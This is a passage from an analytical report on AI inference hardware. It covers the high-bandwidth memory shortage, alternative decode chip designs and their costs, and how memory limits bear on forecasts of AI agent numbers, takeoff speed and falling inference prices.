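|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 over H200 | IPI | Modelled requests per chip | 8 |
| GB300 over H200 | AgentX, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Throughput per megawatt | up to 15 |
| GB300 over H200 | AgentX, Kimi K3 | Throughput per megawatt | up to 80 |
| GB300 over H200 | AA-AgentPerf | Agents per chip | 41 |
| Vera Rubin over GB300 | IPI | Modelled requests per chip | 2.2 |
| Vera Rubin over GB300 | AgentX, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 160 tokens/s | Throughput per megawatt | up to 30 |

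Apart from the index, these figures all come from Nvidia or from reports of its announcements, and most are the best case on a performance curve. The index may be too low for a company that sells fast answers, because a chip near its speed limit performs far worse than its datasheet suggests. For agents that work at ordinary speed, Rubin's gain should be much closer to 2.2 than to 30.

Elmeleegy's explanation of the gain doesn't support the larger number very well either. He credits 4-bit weights and caches, spreading the weights over 72 chips, and moving idle caches to cheaper storage. But a GB300 already has the group of 72 and 4-bit arithmetic, and NVIDIA gives both as reasons for its lead over the H200. The new Vera processor could help by processing tool calls faster, but the early results did not include it. The 3 percent increase in HBM is in capacity, and Rubin also reads that memory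 2.5 times as fast.

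## Can memory supply and new chip designs lift the limit?

Better chips help only companies that can get enough of them, and since 2025 the scarcest part of an AI chip has been its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, so their factories largely determine how many AI chips the world can build. Chip designers are trying to generate more tokens per gigabyte of HBM or to use other kinds of memory.

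### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM is made of DRAM, the same type of memory that phones and computers use as main memory. Each stack consists of thin DRAM dies on a base die, with vertical connections running through them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then mounts the stacks beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the stacks and the processor.

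The first HBM stacks had up to four dies, while HBM4, introduced in 2026, has up to sixteen. Taller stacks are harder to make because one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 99 percent chance of working, 96 percent of four-layer stacks would be usable but only 85 percent of sixteen-layer ones. The capacity of each die is also growing more slowly. Ma and Patterson point out that 8-gigabit DRAM dies appeared in 2014 and that a fourfold increase will take more than ten years, whereas earlier fourfold increases took three to six years.

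More memory therefore requires more factories, which take years to build. SK Hynix announced a $13 billion complex this year that will not start production until 2030, according to Channel 24's *SK Hynix сказали, коли закінчиться дефіцит оперативної пам’яті*. Output is growing, but more slowly than demand. Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, though some of that growth may come from higher prices. TSMC expanded packaging faster. Epoch AI cites estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025.

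### What memory costs and who gets it

Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on the components of their AI chips. Memory's share rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while the share for processor dies stayed at 13 to 14 percent. Total spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, memory's share was 48 to 56 percent in early 2024 and 60 to 67 percent in late 2025, so the rise is clear. The ranges for the two dates overlap if every component's cost is at an extreme of its own range.

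Memory's higher share of cost doesn't prove that it is scarce, because newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200.

Epoch AI also compared the four companies' purchases with world supply. In 2025 they bought over 90 percent of HBM and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic, the wafers from which manufacturers cut leading processors. Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks. The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because hardly anyone else buys HBM, so AI companies would take nearly all of it even if it were plentiful. Export rules also raised the four companies' share. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38 percent of HBM went to other buyers or was unaccounted for, which Epoch AI links to Chinese companies stockpiling before American controls took effect.

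The market is better evidence, since all three HBM makers are effectively sold out and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. AI companies buy only a small share of logic wafers, so they can get more by outbidding phone and computer makers. They can't do this for HBM because they already buy almost all of it. Memory makers can shift production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but that spreads the shortage to other products. Yuan and Long (2026) point out in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that Apple stopped selling its Mac Studio computer with more than 96 GB of memory in 2026.

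HBM became more expensive even before the 2026 shortage. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte rose by 35 percent from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary DDR4 memory fell to about half its 2022 price. Their HBM figures come from a bank report published in 2024, so the 2025 figure must be a forecast. Prices of all kinds of memory surged in 2026. Makers sell HBM under private contracts, so their profits are one of the few public signs of its current price. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion) (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its operating profit was about 80 percent of its revenue, which means it charged about five times its costs.

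### How long will the shortage last?

In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). A year later, it expected demand for memory of all kinds to exceed supply through 2030, citing the difficulty of the newest manufacturing processes and the time it takes to build factories, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026). Reports differ on how long Samsung expects the shortage to last. Channel 24 gives at least 2028, while Denar's *Лоши вести за купувачите, недостигот на RAM меморија може да трае* gives at least 2027 and possibly longer.

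Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, so their contracts are better evidence than their forecasts. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production. This suggests that large buyers also expect memory to be scarce through 2028, but it is weak evidence about 2029 and 2030.

Memory has often swung from shortage to oversupply. Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors were worried in July 2026 about another oversupply, and Howell (2026) also discusses the risk of overcapacity in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half since mid-year, partly because investors feared that spending on AI would slow.

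SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, argues that the next downturn will be milder because makers increasingly build AI memory to a particular customer's design, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of 2030* (2026). Custom designs would help only if customers have to pay for what they ordered, because a maker can sell a standard chip to someone else when a buyer cancels but may not find another buyer for a customised one.

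Others expect a different part of the supply chain to become the main limit. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel named ASML as the number one constraint by 2030. ASML is the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. Patel also predicts an enormous memory crunch, so he differs from SK Hynix mainly on what comes after it. Epoch AI likewise expects advanced logic to become scarcer as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to a newer manufacturing process.

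Even if Patel is right, memory may not become plentiful. SK Hynix also uses ASML's lithography machines, and some of its customers have reportedly offered to pay for them. A shortage of these machines would slow the expansion of both processor and memory production.

### The case for separate decode chips

If memory stays scarce, the number of tokens a chip can generate with each gigabyte matters. Ma and Patterson argue that current chips are badly suited to decode because companies designed them mainly for training. Inference chips were usually smaller versions of training chips, and as of January 2026 nobody had built a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference.

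Power measurements support them. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) ran Llama 3 70B on four H100s with 32 requests at a time. The chips used 90 percent of their rated power during prefill but only 34 percent during decode. Such chips reserve only 30 to 40 percent of their power budget for memory connections, so much of the rest goes unused during decode.

*Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) modelled the effect of improving one hardware property at a time. Doubling memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 39 to 49 percent, while doubling peak FLOP/s cut it by at most 1.8 percent. This agrees with the H200 example, where faster arithmetic made no difference at long contexts. Hadidi has worked for d-Matrix, which makes one of the alternative chips in the study, but wrote the paper independently.

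The next table compares several designs, with Rubin as a reference. Most figures come from Hadidi, from Yuan and Long, or from Ma and Patterson, and the Cerebras bandwidth follows from ratios in Yuan and Long. The time column is capacity divided by bandwidth, which is how long a decode step takes when the memory is full.

| Design | Type of memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all | Status |
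|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3, one wafer | SRAM on the processor | 44 GB | about 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms | available |
| Groq 3 LPX, tray of eight chips | SRAM on the processor | 4 GB | 1,200 TB/s | 0.003 ms | announced |
| d-Matrix Raptor, one card | DRAM stacked with the processor | 32 GB | 100 TB/s | 0.3 ms | announced, some figures estimated |
| HBM-CO, one small stack | modified HBM | 0.77 GB | 0.26 TB/s | 3 ms | simulated |
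| Nvidia Rubin, one GPU | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms | reference |
| High-bandwidth flash, one stack | flash | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 310 ms | in development |
| Skymizer HTX-301, eight-chip card | ordinary DDR5 | 512 GB | 0.82 TB/s | 630 ms | announced |

### SRAM on the processor

SRAM is memory built into the processor, so the chip doesn't have to fetch weights from outside. Cerebras makes one processor from a whole silicon wafer and spreads the memory across it, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes. Groq connects many smaller chips. Both systems can read their entire memory in a few millionths of a second.

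However, SRAM takes much more silicon per bit than DRAM. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 400 GB at 4 bits per weight. Yuan and Long calculate that holding it would require about 1,700 of Groq's original chips or nine Cerebras wafers, not counting caches. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew on-chip memory and that Groq and Cerebras both later had to add external DRAM. SambaNova, another chip company, combines SRAM with HBM and a large pool of DDR memory.

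Nvidia now uses Groq's technology to run only part of the model. On its Vera Rubin platform, Rubin GPUs handle attention during decode, and Groq 3 LPX chips handle the feed-forward layers of mixture-of-experts models. This split keeps the caches, which grow with every token, in the GPUs' large HBM and puts the expert weights, whose size is fixed, in the LPX chips' fast SRAM.

Holding 400 GB of weights would still require 100 Groq trays, which would draw 300 kW at Hadidi's estimate of 3 kW per tray. Two Rubin GPUs could hold the same weights and would draw 3.6 kW. The trays would read the weights thousands of times faster, but that is useful only if a company has enough work to keep the trays busy or can charge a great deal for speed.

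Each token also has to travel between the two groups of chips twice in every mixture-of-experts layer, or 116 times in DeepSeek-V3. Hadidi compared this arrangement with one that keeps all of decode on the same chips. Both had separate chips for prefill and the same power budget, and each request had to meet limits on waiting time. Splitting decode did not reliably serve more requests per kilowatt, and most of the central estimates were higher without the split.

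Hadidi's result comes from modeling, not from a test of Nvidia's product, and a company that wants the highest speed regardless of power might still prefer the split. ByteDance reports using the split on nearly 10,000 GPUs, so it can be worthwhile in practice. Still, Hadidi's result suggests that most of the benefit comes from fast memory and good links, whether or not companies divide the model this way.

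### DRAM stacked with the processor

All data from HBM passes through connections along the processor's edge. If designers put DRAM directly above or below the processor, they can spread the connections over the whole surface. This allows much higher bandwidth, and the shorter distance saves power. But heat escapes less easily from a stack than from a flat chip. To limit heat, Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic units more slowly, which slows decode only slightly.

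The Raptor card applies this idea with two chips and 32 GB of memory. By Hadidi's figures, Raptor cards read about 118 TB/s per kilowatt, eleven times as much as Rubin GPUs, but hold only 38 GB per kilowatt, compared with 160 GB for Rubin GPUs.

The example from earlier sections shows how much of this bandwidth remains useful. Llama 3.1 70B with 8-bit weights would need three Raptor cards, which together hold 96 GB. The weights leave 26 GB for caches, enough for two requests of 32,000 tokens, while a single Rubin GPU has room for twenty. The table assumes that each Raptor card holds a third of the model's layers, so the cards exchange data only a few times per token, and it leaves out all delays.

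| | Three Raptor cards | One Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated power | 2.5 kW | 1.8 kW |
| Requests that fit | 2 | 20 |
| Serial speed (tokens/s per request) | 1,240 | 69 |
| Throughput (tokens/s) | 2,500 | 1,400 |
| Throughput per kilowatt | 980 | 760 |

Each user of the Raptor cards gets tokens 18 times as fast as on the Rubin GPU, but throughput per kilowatt is only about 1.3 times as high. The cards spend most of their time reading the same 70 GB of weights for two users, while each read on the Rubin GPU serves twenty. With DeepSeek-V2's smaller cache, eleven requests would fit on the cards, and their throughput per kilowatt would rise to about 1.5 times the GPU's. Delays in a real system would reduce this advantage, because the Raptor cards' steps are so short that delays would slow them more.

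Designers can also put processors in or near the memory. Ma and Patterson distinguish two versions. Small processors inside each DRAM die can reach five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, but programmers have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to exchange data, which Ma and Patterson consider too hard for large models in datacentres. Processors on a separate die close to the memory reach two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt and can work with pieces of 16 to 32 GB.

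The simplest form of the second version is customised HBM, in which the base die under the DRAM also does arithmetic. It reuses the existing stack, so its bandwidth stays the same, but it uses a half to a third of the power. The power saving could let a datacentre run more chips on the same supply, but it doesn't make a single chain of reasoning faster.

### Smaller stacks of HBM

From the first HBM generation to HBM4, the maximum bandwidth of a stack rose from 128 to 2,048 GB/s and its maximum capacity from 4 to 64 GB. Both grew sixteenfold, so a company that wants more bandwidth has always had to buy more capacity too. Adiletta and colleagues calculate that a system built from HBM3E stacks could read everything it stores in one millisecond only if 97 percent of its memory were left empty. Reading a full memory that fast takes 1 TB/s per gigabyte, and an HBM3E stack provides 1.28 TB/s for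 48 GB, or about 27 GB/s per gigabyte.

The proposed Reasoning Processing Unit (RPU) uses smaller memory stacks, called HBM-CO. In an ordinary stack, four DRAM dies provide the full bandwidth. Further dies share the same connections and add only capacity, so designers can remove them. They can also shrink the storage inside each die, because only a few of its sections have to work at once to use the full bandwidth. The smallest proposed stack holds 0.77 GB and delivers 256 GB/s. It needs less energy per bit than an ordinary stack because the data travels through shorter wires.

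Each gigabyte would cost 1.8 times as much as in HBM3E, because even a small stack needs a base die and connections, but the whole stack would cost about one thirty-fifth as much. Adiletta and colleagues estimate that it would provide five times the bandwidth per dollar, although their own figures imply about seven. These costs are all modeled, and no manufacturer has quoted a price for such a stack.

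The RPU also divides its arithmetic among many small chips, which together have more edge for memory connections than one large chip of the same area. For example, cutting a square into sixteen equal squares makes the total edge four times as long. The RPU gives 70 to 80 percent of its power to memory connections.

In simulations with Llama 3 405B, an RPU answered up to 45 times as fast as an H100 system with the same power rating and reached up to 18.6 times the throughput. The RPU offers a little over twice the bandwidth for the same power, and the H100s used only 32 percent of their bandwidth in the test with Llama 3 70B. Even if the RPU used all of its bandwidth, these two differences would make it only six or seven times as fast. The rest of the gain would have to come from other differences, such as shorter delays between chips, or from a test that especially disadvantages the H100s.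 Nobody has built an RPU, so the 45-fold speedup is best treated as an upper limit.

The small stacks are meant for serving a few users who want fast answers. DeepSeek-R1 takes up 400 GB, which would fill more than 500 of them, and each long context would need several more. The stacks would therefore be of little use to a company that batches many long requests.

### Flash for the weights

Flash is the memory in solid-state drives. SanDisk proposed stacking flash dies the way manufacturers stack DRAM in HBM, and SK Hynix later joined the work. Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack of high-bandwidth flash would hold 512 GB and deliver 1.6 TB/s. A 48 GB stack of HBM4 has the same bandwidth, so the flash stack would improve only capacity. Flash capacity still doubles about every three years.

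Flash takes microseconds to start each read and delivers data in blocks of about 4,000 bytes. It also wears out when software writes to it often. Neither problem matters much for weights, which stay the same during inference, but a KV cache changes with every token. On the H200, Llama 3.1 70B at a context of 1,000 tokens produces 7,400 tokens per second, each adding 328 KB to the cache. Writing this cache to flash would fill a whole stack in three and a half minutes and overwrite it about 150,000 times a year. Ma and Patterson therefore recommend flash for weights and for text that rarely changes, such as a large code database, and expect every system to need DRAM as well.

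Mixtures of experts seem well suited to flash. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 552 billion weights would take up 276 GB and fit in one flash stack. For a single request, the chip would read about 8 GB per token, which would take 5 milliseconds. With a large batch, it would read nearly all 276 GB at each step, which would take about 170 milliseconds. Flash can make it cheaper to store a huge model, but a company with many users would need several stacks to serve it at an acceptable speed.

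### Cheap chips with ordinary memory

To analyze cost, Yuan and Long compare chips by their peak arithmetic per gigabyte of memory capacity, as well as by their ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. The per-gigabyte figure shows how much arithmetic a company has to buy just to fit its model in memory. An H100 has 12.4 TFLOP/s per gigabyte at 16 bits, so holding DeepSeek-R1 on H100s means buying about 5,000 TFLOP/s, even for a single user.

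Some argue for chips with much less arithmetic capacity, more memory and deliberately lower bandwidth. Their example is the HTX-301 from the Taiwanese company Skymizer, which uses an old manufacturing process and ordinary DDR5 memory. One eight-chip card holds DeepSeek-R1 and costs about $19,000, compared with $350,000 for a machine with eight H100s.

| System for DeepSeek-R1 | Users | Purchase price | Cost per million tokens |
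|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip HTX-301 card | 1 | $19,000 | $20 |
| Server with four smaller HTX-301 cards | 2 | $28,000 | $12 |
| Eight such servers | 16 | $224,000 | $12 |
| Machine with eight H100s | 16 | $350,000 | $21 |
| Cluster of 96 H100s | thousands | over $4 million | $0.26 |

The low entry price helps a hospital or government office that wants to run a large model on its own premises for a few people. The lower cost per token is less certain. The HTX-301 figures are the cards' rated speeds, and Skymizer's chief executive helped Yuan and Long with prices and capabilities. The figures for the eight H100s come from a public benchmark in which each user got 17 tokens per second.

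That benchmark left most of the H100s' bandwidth unused. If tokens are routed to experts at random, a batch of 16 tokens uses about 40 percent of the experts, so each step reads roughly 135 GB. At 17 steps per second, that is about 9 percent of the machine's bandwidth. The HTX-301 server reaches 36 percent of its own bandwidth at its rated speed. If better software let the H100s reach 36 percent too, their cost would fall to about $5 per million tokens, less than half the HTX-301's cost.

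Companies with many users have even less reason to switch. Generating a token costs about 46 times as much on the HTX-301 server as on the large cluster, where each read of the weights serves thousands of users. Yuan and Long accept that their design cannot compete at that scale. The server would also take well over an hour to write a chain of 100,000 tokens at its speed of 16 to 20 tokens per second.

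Yuan and Long consider the supply chain the design's decisive advantage, because the design avoids HBM, CoWoS and advanced logic. But DDR5 is also DRAM, and the shortage affects it too. At their price of $20 per gigabyte, the memory in the eight-chip card costs about $10,000, more than half the cost of the card's parts. If DDR5 doubled in price, the card would cost about 50 percent more.

### Which designs need less scarce DRAM?

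Only the SRAM machines and flash stacks in the table store their data without DRAM, and both usually need some DRAM alongside them. When Nvidia combines Groq chips with its Rubin GPUs, the caches still fill the GPUs' HBM. The SRAM machines also replace DRAM with large amounts of logic silicon. AI companies can get more of that silicon today by outbidding phone makers, but if lithography becomes the main limit by 2030, as Patel expects, makers of SRAM machines would be competing for the scarcest input.

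A new chip design that still uses DRAM can generate more text from the same amount of it. In the Llama example, the three Raptor cards generate about 26 tokens per second for every gigabyte of memory, compared with about 5 for the Rubin GPU and about 1.6 for the H200. Faster memory lets a chip finish each request sooner, so the request's cache takes up space for less time. The advantage shrinks when agents spend much of their time waiting for tools while their caches stay in memory.

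Specialised chips are also risky because companies must order them before knowing what future models will need. DeepSeek reduced its cache per token fourfold between June and September 2026, which is less time than it takes to design a chip. Hadidi estimated that companies that commit to hardware too early typically lose 36 percent of achievable performance if they keep the original division of work between their chips, and 9 percent if they reassign the work on the same chips. General-purpose GPUs make such changes easier, which may be worth more to a large company than the best possible ratio of bandwidth to capacity for this year's model.

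## What does a memory limit change in forecasts of AI progress?

Many forecasts of AI progress depend on takeoff, the speed at which AI goes from human-level ability to far greater ability. To estimate it, a forecaster needs to know how many copies of a model can run at once, how fast each copy thinks and how capable each copy is. Different properties of the hardware limit these quantities, so scarce memory limits some more than others.

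| Quantity | Hardware that mainly limits it |
|---|---|
| Number of copies | Total memory capacity and bandwidth |
| Speed of one copy | Bandwidth per chip, delays between chips |
| Ability of one copy | Arithmetic in pretraining, memory bandwidth in rollouts and long chains of reasoning |

Doubling the stock of chips doubles the number of copies of a model that can run at once, but it doesn't make each copy faster. The number of copies also depends heavily on the model's design. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, stores more than 300 times as much cache per token as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

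### How many agents could the memory run?

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use the supply of memory to estimate how many AI agents could run at once. They start with HBM because it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. From projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027, they calculate how many GB300-equivalent GPUs the industry could produce, then multiply by the number of agents each GPU can run. An agent here is one continuous session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

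According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, 33 to 171 million agents using today's leading models could run simultaneously, based on HBM supply, serving benchmarks and the cost of an agent-hour. If they ran all 168 hours of the week, they would supply the working hours of roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees, who each work about 40 hours a week. By comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

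With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as with a leading model. The choice of model therefore affects the result more than any plausible error in the forecast of memory shipments. If Li and Bye used the 57.5 agents per GB300 that Wccftech reports for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, their forecast is equivalent to about 33 million GB300s, each of which would run only one to five agents of a leading model.

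That low number is the least certain part of the estimate, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how much memory their models need. Memory use can be estimated indirectly from the cost of an agent-hour, but a cost inferred from prices includes the seller's profit, which would make the estimated number of agents too low. Construction delays could make it too high by keeping finished chips out of datacentres. Companies will also use many of the chips for training and experiments, so the estimate is an upper limit on how many agents will work for customers.

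Li and Bye also calculate that the agents would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices. Dividing that revenue by the hours the agents would work gives a price of $9 to $92 per agent-hour, depending on which end of the revenue range is paired with which end of the range for hours. At the upper end, a leading agent would cost more per hour than many of the people it might replace, although it may do more in that hour.

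An agent-hour is a poor substitute for an hour of human work, because agents often work much faster than people and the quality of their work varies. Li and Bye therefore compare only working hours, and that comparison is weak evidence of whether a hundred million agents could do the research of even a few thousand good scientists.

### A million copies at fifty times human speed

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, with many copies running at very high speed. The scenario's hardware estimates come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. This would take 6 percent of the company's computing capacity, mostly in specialised inference chips.

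Dean's detailed table has lower figures for the same quarter, with 600,000 copies each generating 430 tokens per second. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 320 words per second, or 32 times human speed. The summary's figures imply about 2.6 times as many tokens per second in total as the table's. The table is better to test because it also specifies the model, which has the equivalent of 2 trillion dense weights at 8 bits each.

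Dean and Epoch AI nearly agree on the total amount of hardware. Dean expected companies to add chips equivalent to 96 million H100s from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's newer estimate implies 33 million GB300s, which equal about 83 million H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. Dean's copies would use about 1 percent of the world's capacity, and 1 percent of the agents in Epoch AI's estimate is 330,000 to 1.7 million. The number of copies in *AI 2027* is therefore reasonable, but Dean's copies also run about ten times as fast as ordinary agents.

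Dean gets much of that speed from an imagined chip with the silicon area of sixty H100s, 17.8 TB of HBM and 720 TB/s of bandwidth. Half a rack of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, or 36 of them, has the same bandwidth. The company would need 10,000 of the imagined chips, and Nvidia could supply the same total bandwidth with about 5,000 Rubin racks, without anyone designing a special chip.

The bandwidth is also sufficient. Ten thousand chips can read 7.2 million TB per second, and 600,000 agents running at 430 tokens per second generate 258 million tokens per second, so the chips can read 28 GB for each token. If each chip held its own copy of the weights and ran 60 agents, reading the 2 TB of weights would use 33 GB per token, which exceeds that limit. Spreading one set of weights over ten chips and sharing it among 600 agents reduces this to 3.3 GB per token, leaving plenty of bandwidth to read the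 caches.

Spreading the model over several chips makes the delays between them important. Dean gives 250 layers for a model with 10 trillion weights. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of model size, as in the family of models Erdil used, a model with 2 trillion weights has about 167. With four exchanges per layer and Erdil's fixed delay of 10.8 microseconds per exchange, a pass takes at least 7.2 milliseconds. The target of 430 tokens per second allows only 2.3 milliseconds per token. Guessing ahead could produce about three tokens per pass, which would raise the limit to about 420 tokens per second, not counting the time the chips take to read memory.

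Nvidia's researchers assume three exchanges per layer at 1.5 microseconds each, or about 0.75 milliseconds in total. In the remaining 1.6 milliseconds, ten of Dean's chips could read the weights and about 15 GB of cache for each agent. So 430 tokens per second is achievable with links as fast as engineers think feasible, but not with the delays of 2024 hardware. Dean assumes in his table that communication between chips would barely change the result. The speed claim depends mostly on that assumption, and the summary's figure of 500 words per second depends on it even more.

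Some evidence suggests that hardware is improving. TileRT's 500 tokens per second on a B200 server already exceeds Dean's figure, though it used a smaller model and didn't have hundreds of users sharing the chips.

Dean's estimates of cache size now look pessimistic. For the larger model, he fits 440 requests of 20,000 tokens into 11 TB, or 25 GB each. With separate keys and values for every head at 4 bits, his dimensions would give 250 GB, so he must have assumed some sharing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs less than 0.02 GB for the same length. Smaller caches would let the company run more copies but would not shorten the delays between chips.

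Even in Dean's calculation, running copies of a model faster reduces their total output. With the larger model, a thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each fast copy runs 30 times as quickly, but together the fast copies generate only a fifteenth as many tokens. For a takeoff driven by research, the better choice depends on how much of the research has to happen in sequence. Slow copies are better if most of it can run in parallel.

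Running more copies of AI researchers may not help much either. Dean keeps their share of compute at 6 percent because, in his scenario, the company has more than enough research labour but too little compute for experiments, which take 35 percent of the total by late 2027. If he is right, a memory shortage that halved the number of copies would slow research by much less than half, unless it also slowed the experiments.

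### Is demand for tokens outrunning supply?

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI asked how many tokens the chips of late 2025 could produce if they all served Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. It counted only Nvidia's 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up about 40 percent of the world's arithmetic capacity, and required at least 35 tokens per second for each user.

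The calculation is a roofline analysis that assumes servers use arithmetic units left idle during decode to process the next users' prompts. Epoch AI then adjusted the results to match 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. The best fit was 65 percent of peak arithmetic speed, 30 percent of peak bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The low bandwidth figure includes time spent moving data between chips.

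Epoch AI estimated that demand would reach 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second if the about 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and some Apple engineers may reportedly spend $300 a day. Token use at Google and across all providers has grown about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. The last two columns extend these growth rates, treating the supply and demand figures as if they applied to the same date.

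| Prompt and reply (tokens) | Supply (output tokens/s) | Time until high demand exceeds supply | Time until low demand exceeds supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 18 months | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | already exceeded | 10 months |

The shortage for agents in the bottom row is mostly one of arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn, so the server has to process the whole prompt from the beginning. A GB200 rack reaches its arithmetic limit with about 870 users at 8,000-token prompts, but with only 130 at 25,000-token prompts. In practice, agents mostly reread text that the server has kept in its cache, according to the OpenRouter figures from Tom's Hardware. That avoids most of the arithmetic, so the supply for agents should be well above half a billion tokens per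 second.

Cached text also makes token counts overstate demand, because the number of tokens can grow tenfold while the chips' work grows much less. Demand may also have shifted to smaller models, which would further reduce the load, but nobody outside the companies knows how the tokens are split between large and small models.

Still, other evidence suggests that capacity is short. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours, and analysts expect HBM supply to meet only about 60 percent of demand by the end of 2027, according to Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of large models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. The most capable models would then go to those who can pay most, such as programmers and the AI laboratories. A shortage could therefore slow the spread of AI through the economy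 more than it slows AI research.

Li and Bye worry about the opposite problem, a glut of agents. Their warning is consistent with a shortage in 2026 because it concerns capacity arriving by the end of 2027. If leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach roughly $1 trillion by then, well short of the $2.6 trillion or more that a fifth of the new hardware could earn at current prices. Either customers will spend far more than the trend suggests, or prices will have to fall. Buyers of compute have not slowed down yet. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

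### Does an expensive ability stay expensive?

Toby Ord expects reasoning models to slow progress because companies pay for inference each time someone uses a model, whereas they can spread the cost of training over all users. If a new ability depends on long chains of reasoning, providing it to the thousandth user costs about as much as providing it to the first. The ability would therefore be expensive at first, run in few copies, and spread slowly.

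A memory limit strengthens this argument. When caches fill the chips' memory, a reasoning chain ten times as long can take up to a hundred times as much chip time, so the same hardware could complete as few as a hundredth as many of the longer tasks.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI accepts that the first users may pay a lot but doubts that the price will stay high. Companies can train smaller models on a large model's reasoning, shorten the reasoning and reduce the cost of each token. Together with better chips, these changes have lowered the price of a given ability roughly five- to tenfold a year. If an AI system can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000, a tenfold annual decline would lower the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At that point, $50 million would buy 100,000 such jobs instead of 1,000.

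Newer data show an even faster decline. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a given level of performance falls by just under half every quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The main measure is the price of answering one GPQA Diamond question with a model that gets at least 81.25 percent right. In one comparison at a slightly lower score, the price fell much faster than this trend. An OpenAI model from January 2025, probably o3-mini, cost $0.30 per question, and about a year and a half later GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for $0.0004, a 750-fold drop.

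How fast costs fall varies with the task and over time. On FrontierMath, costs hardly moved for a year and then fell steeply in mid-2026. Across five benchmarks, they fell by 66 percent a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year), but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later (less than fivefold a year). At the slower rate, the $50,000 job would still cost about $2,300 after two years. But if the decline slows as each ability gets older, instead of everywhere at once, new abilities would still become cheap quickly in their first year.

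Benchmarks probably exaggerate how fast costs have fallen. Costs fell faster on tests without randomised elements, which suggests that companies train models for the tests. Epoch AI also notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but are more brittle on other tasks. It adds that models below some size may be unable to do good agentic work, however they are trained. The price per question predicts the cost of answering questions better than it predicts the cost of running an agent for a week.

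Even so, prices fall too fast for Ord's argument to support a slow takeoff lasting many years. Many more users could afford an ability at a tenth or even a quarter of its first-year price. His argument works better for the months just after a new ability appears. That period matters most for AI research, because a laboratory will want to use its newest model immediately rather than wait a year for the price to fall. But laboratories are also the customers best able to pay, so high launch costs would limit them mainly if they needed hundreds of thousands of copies at once.

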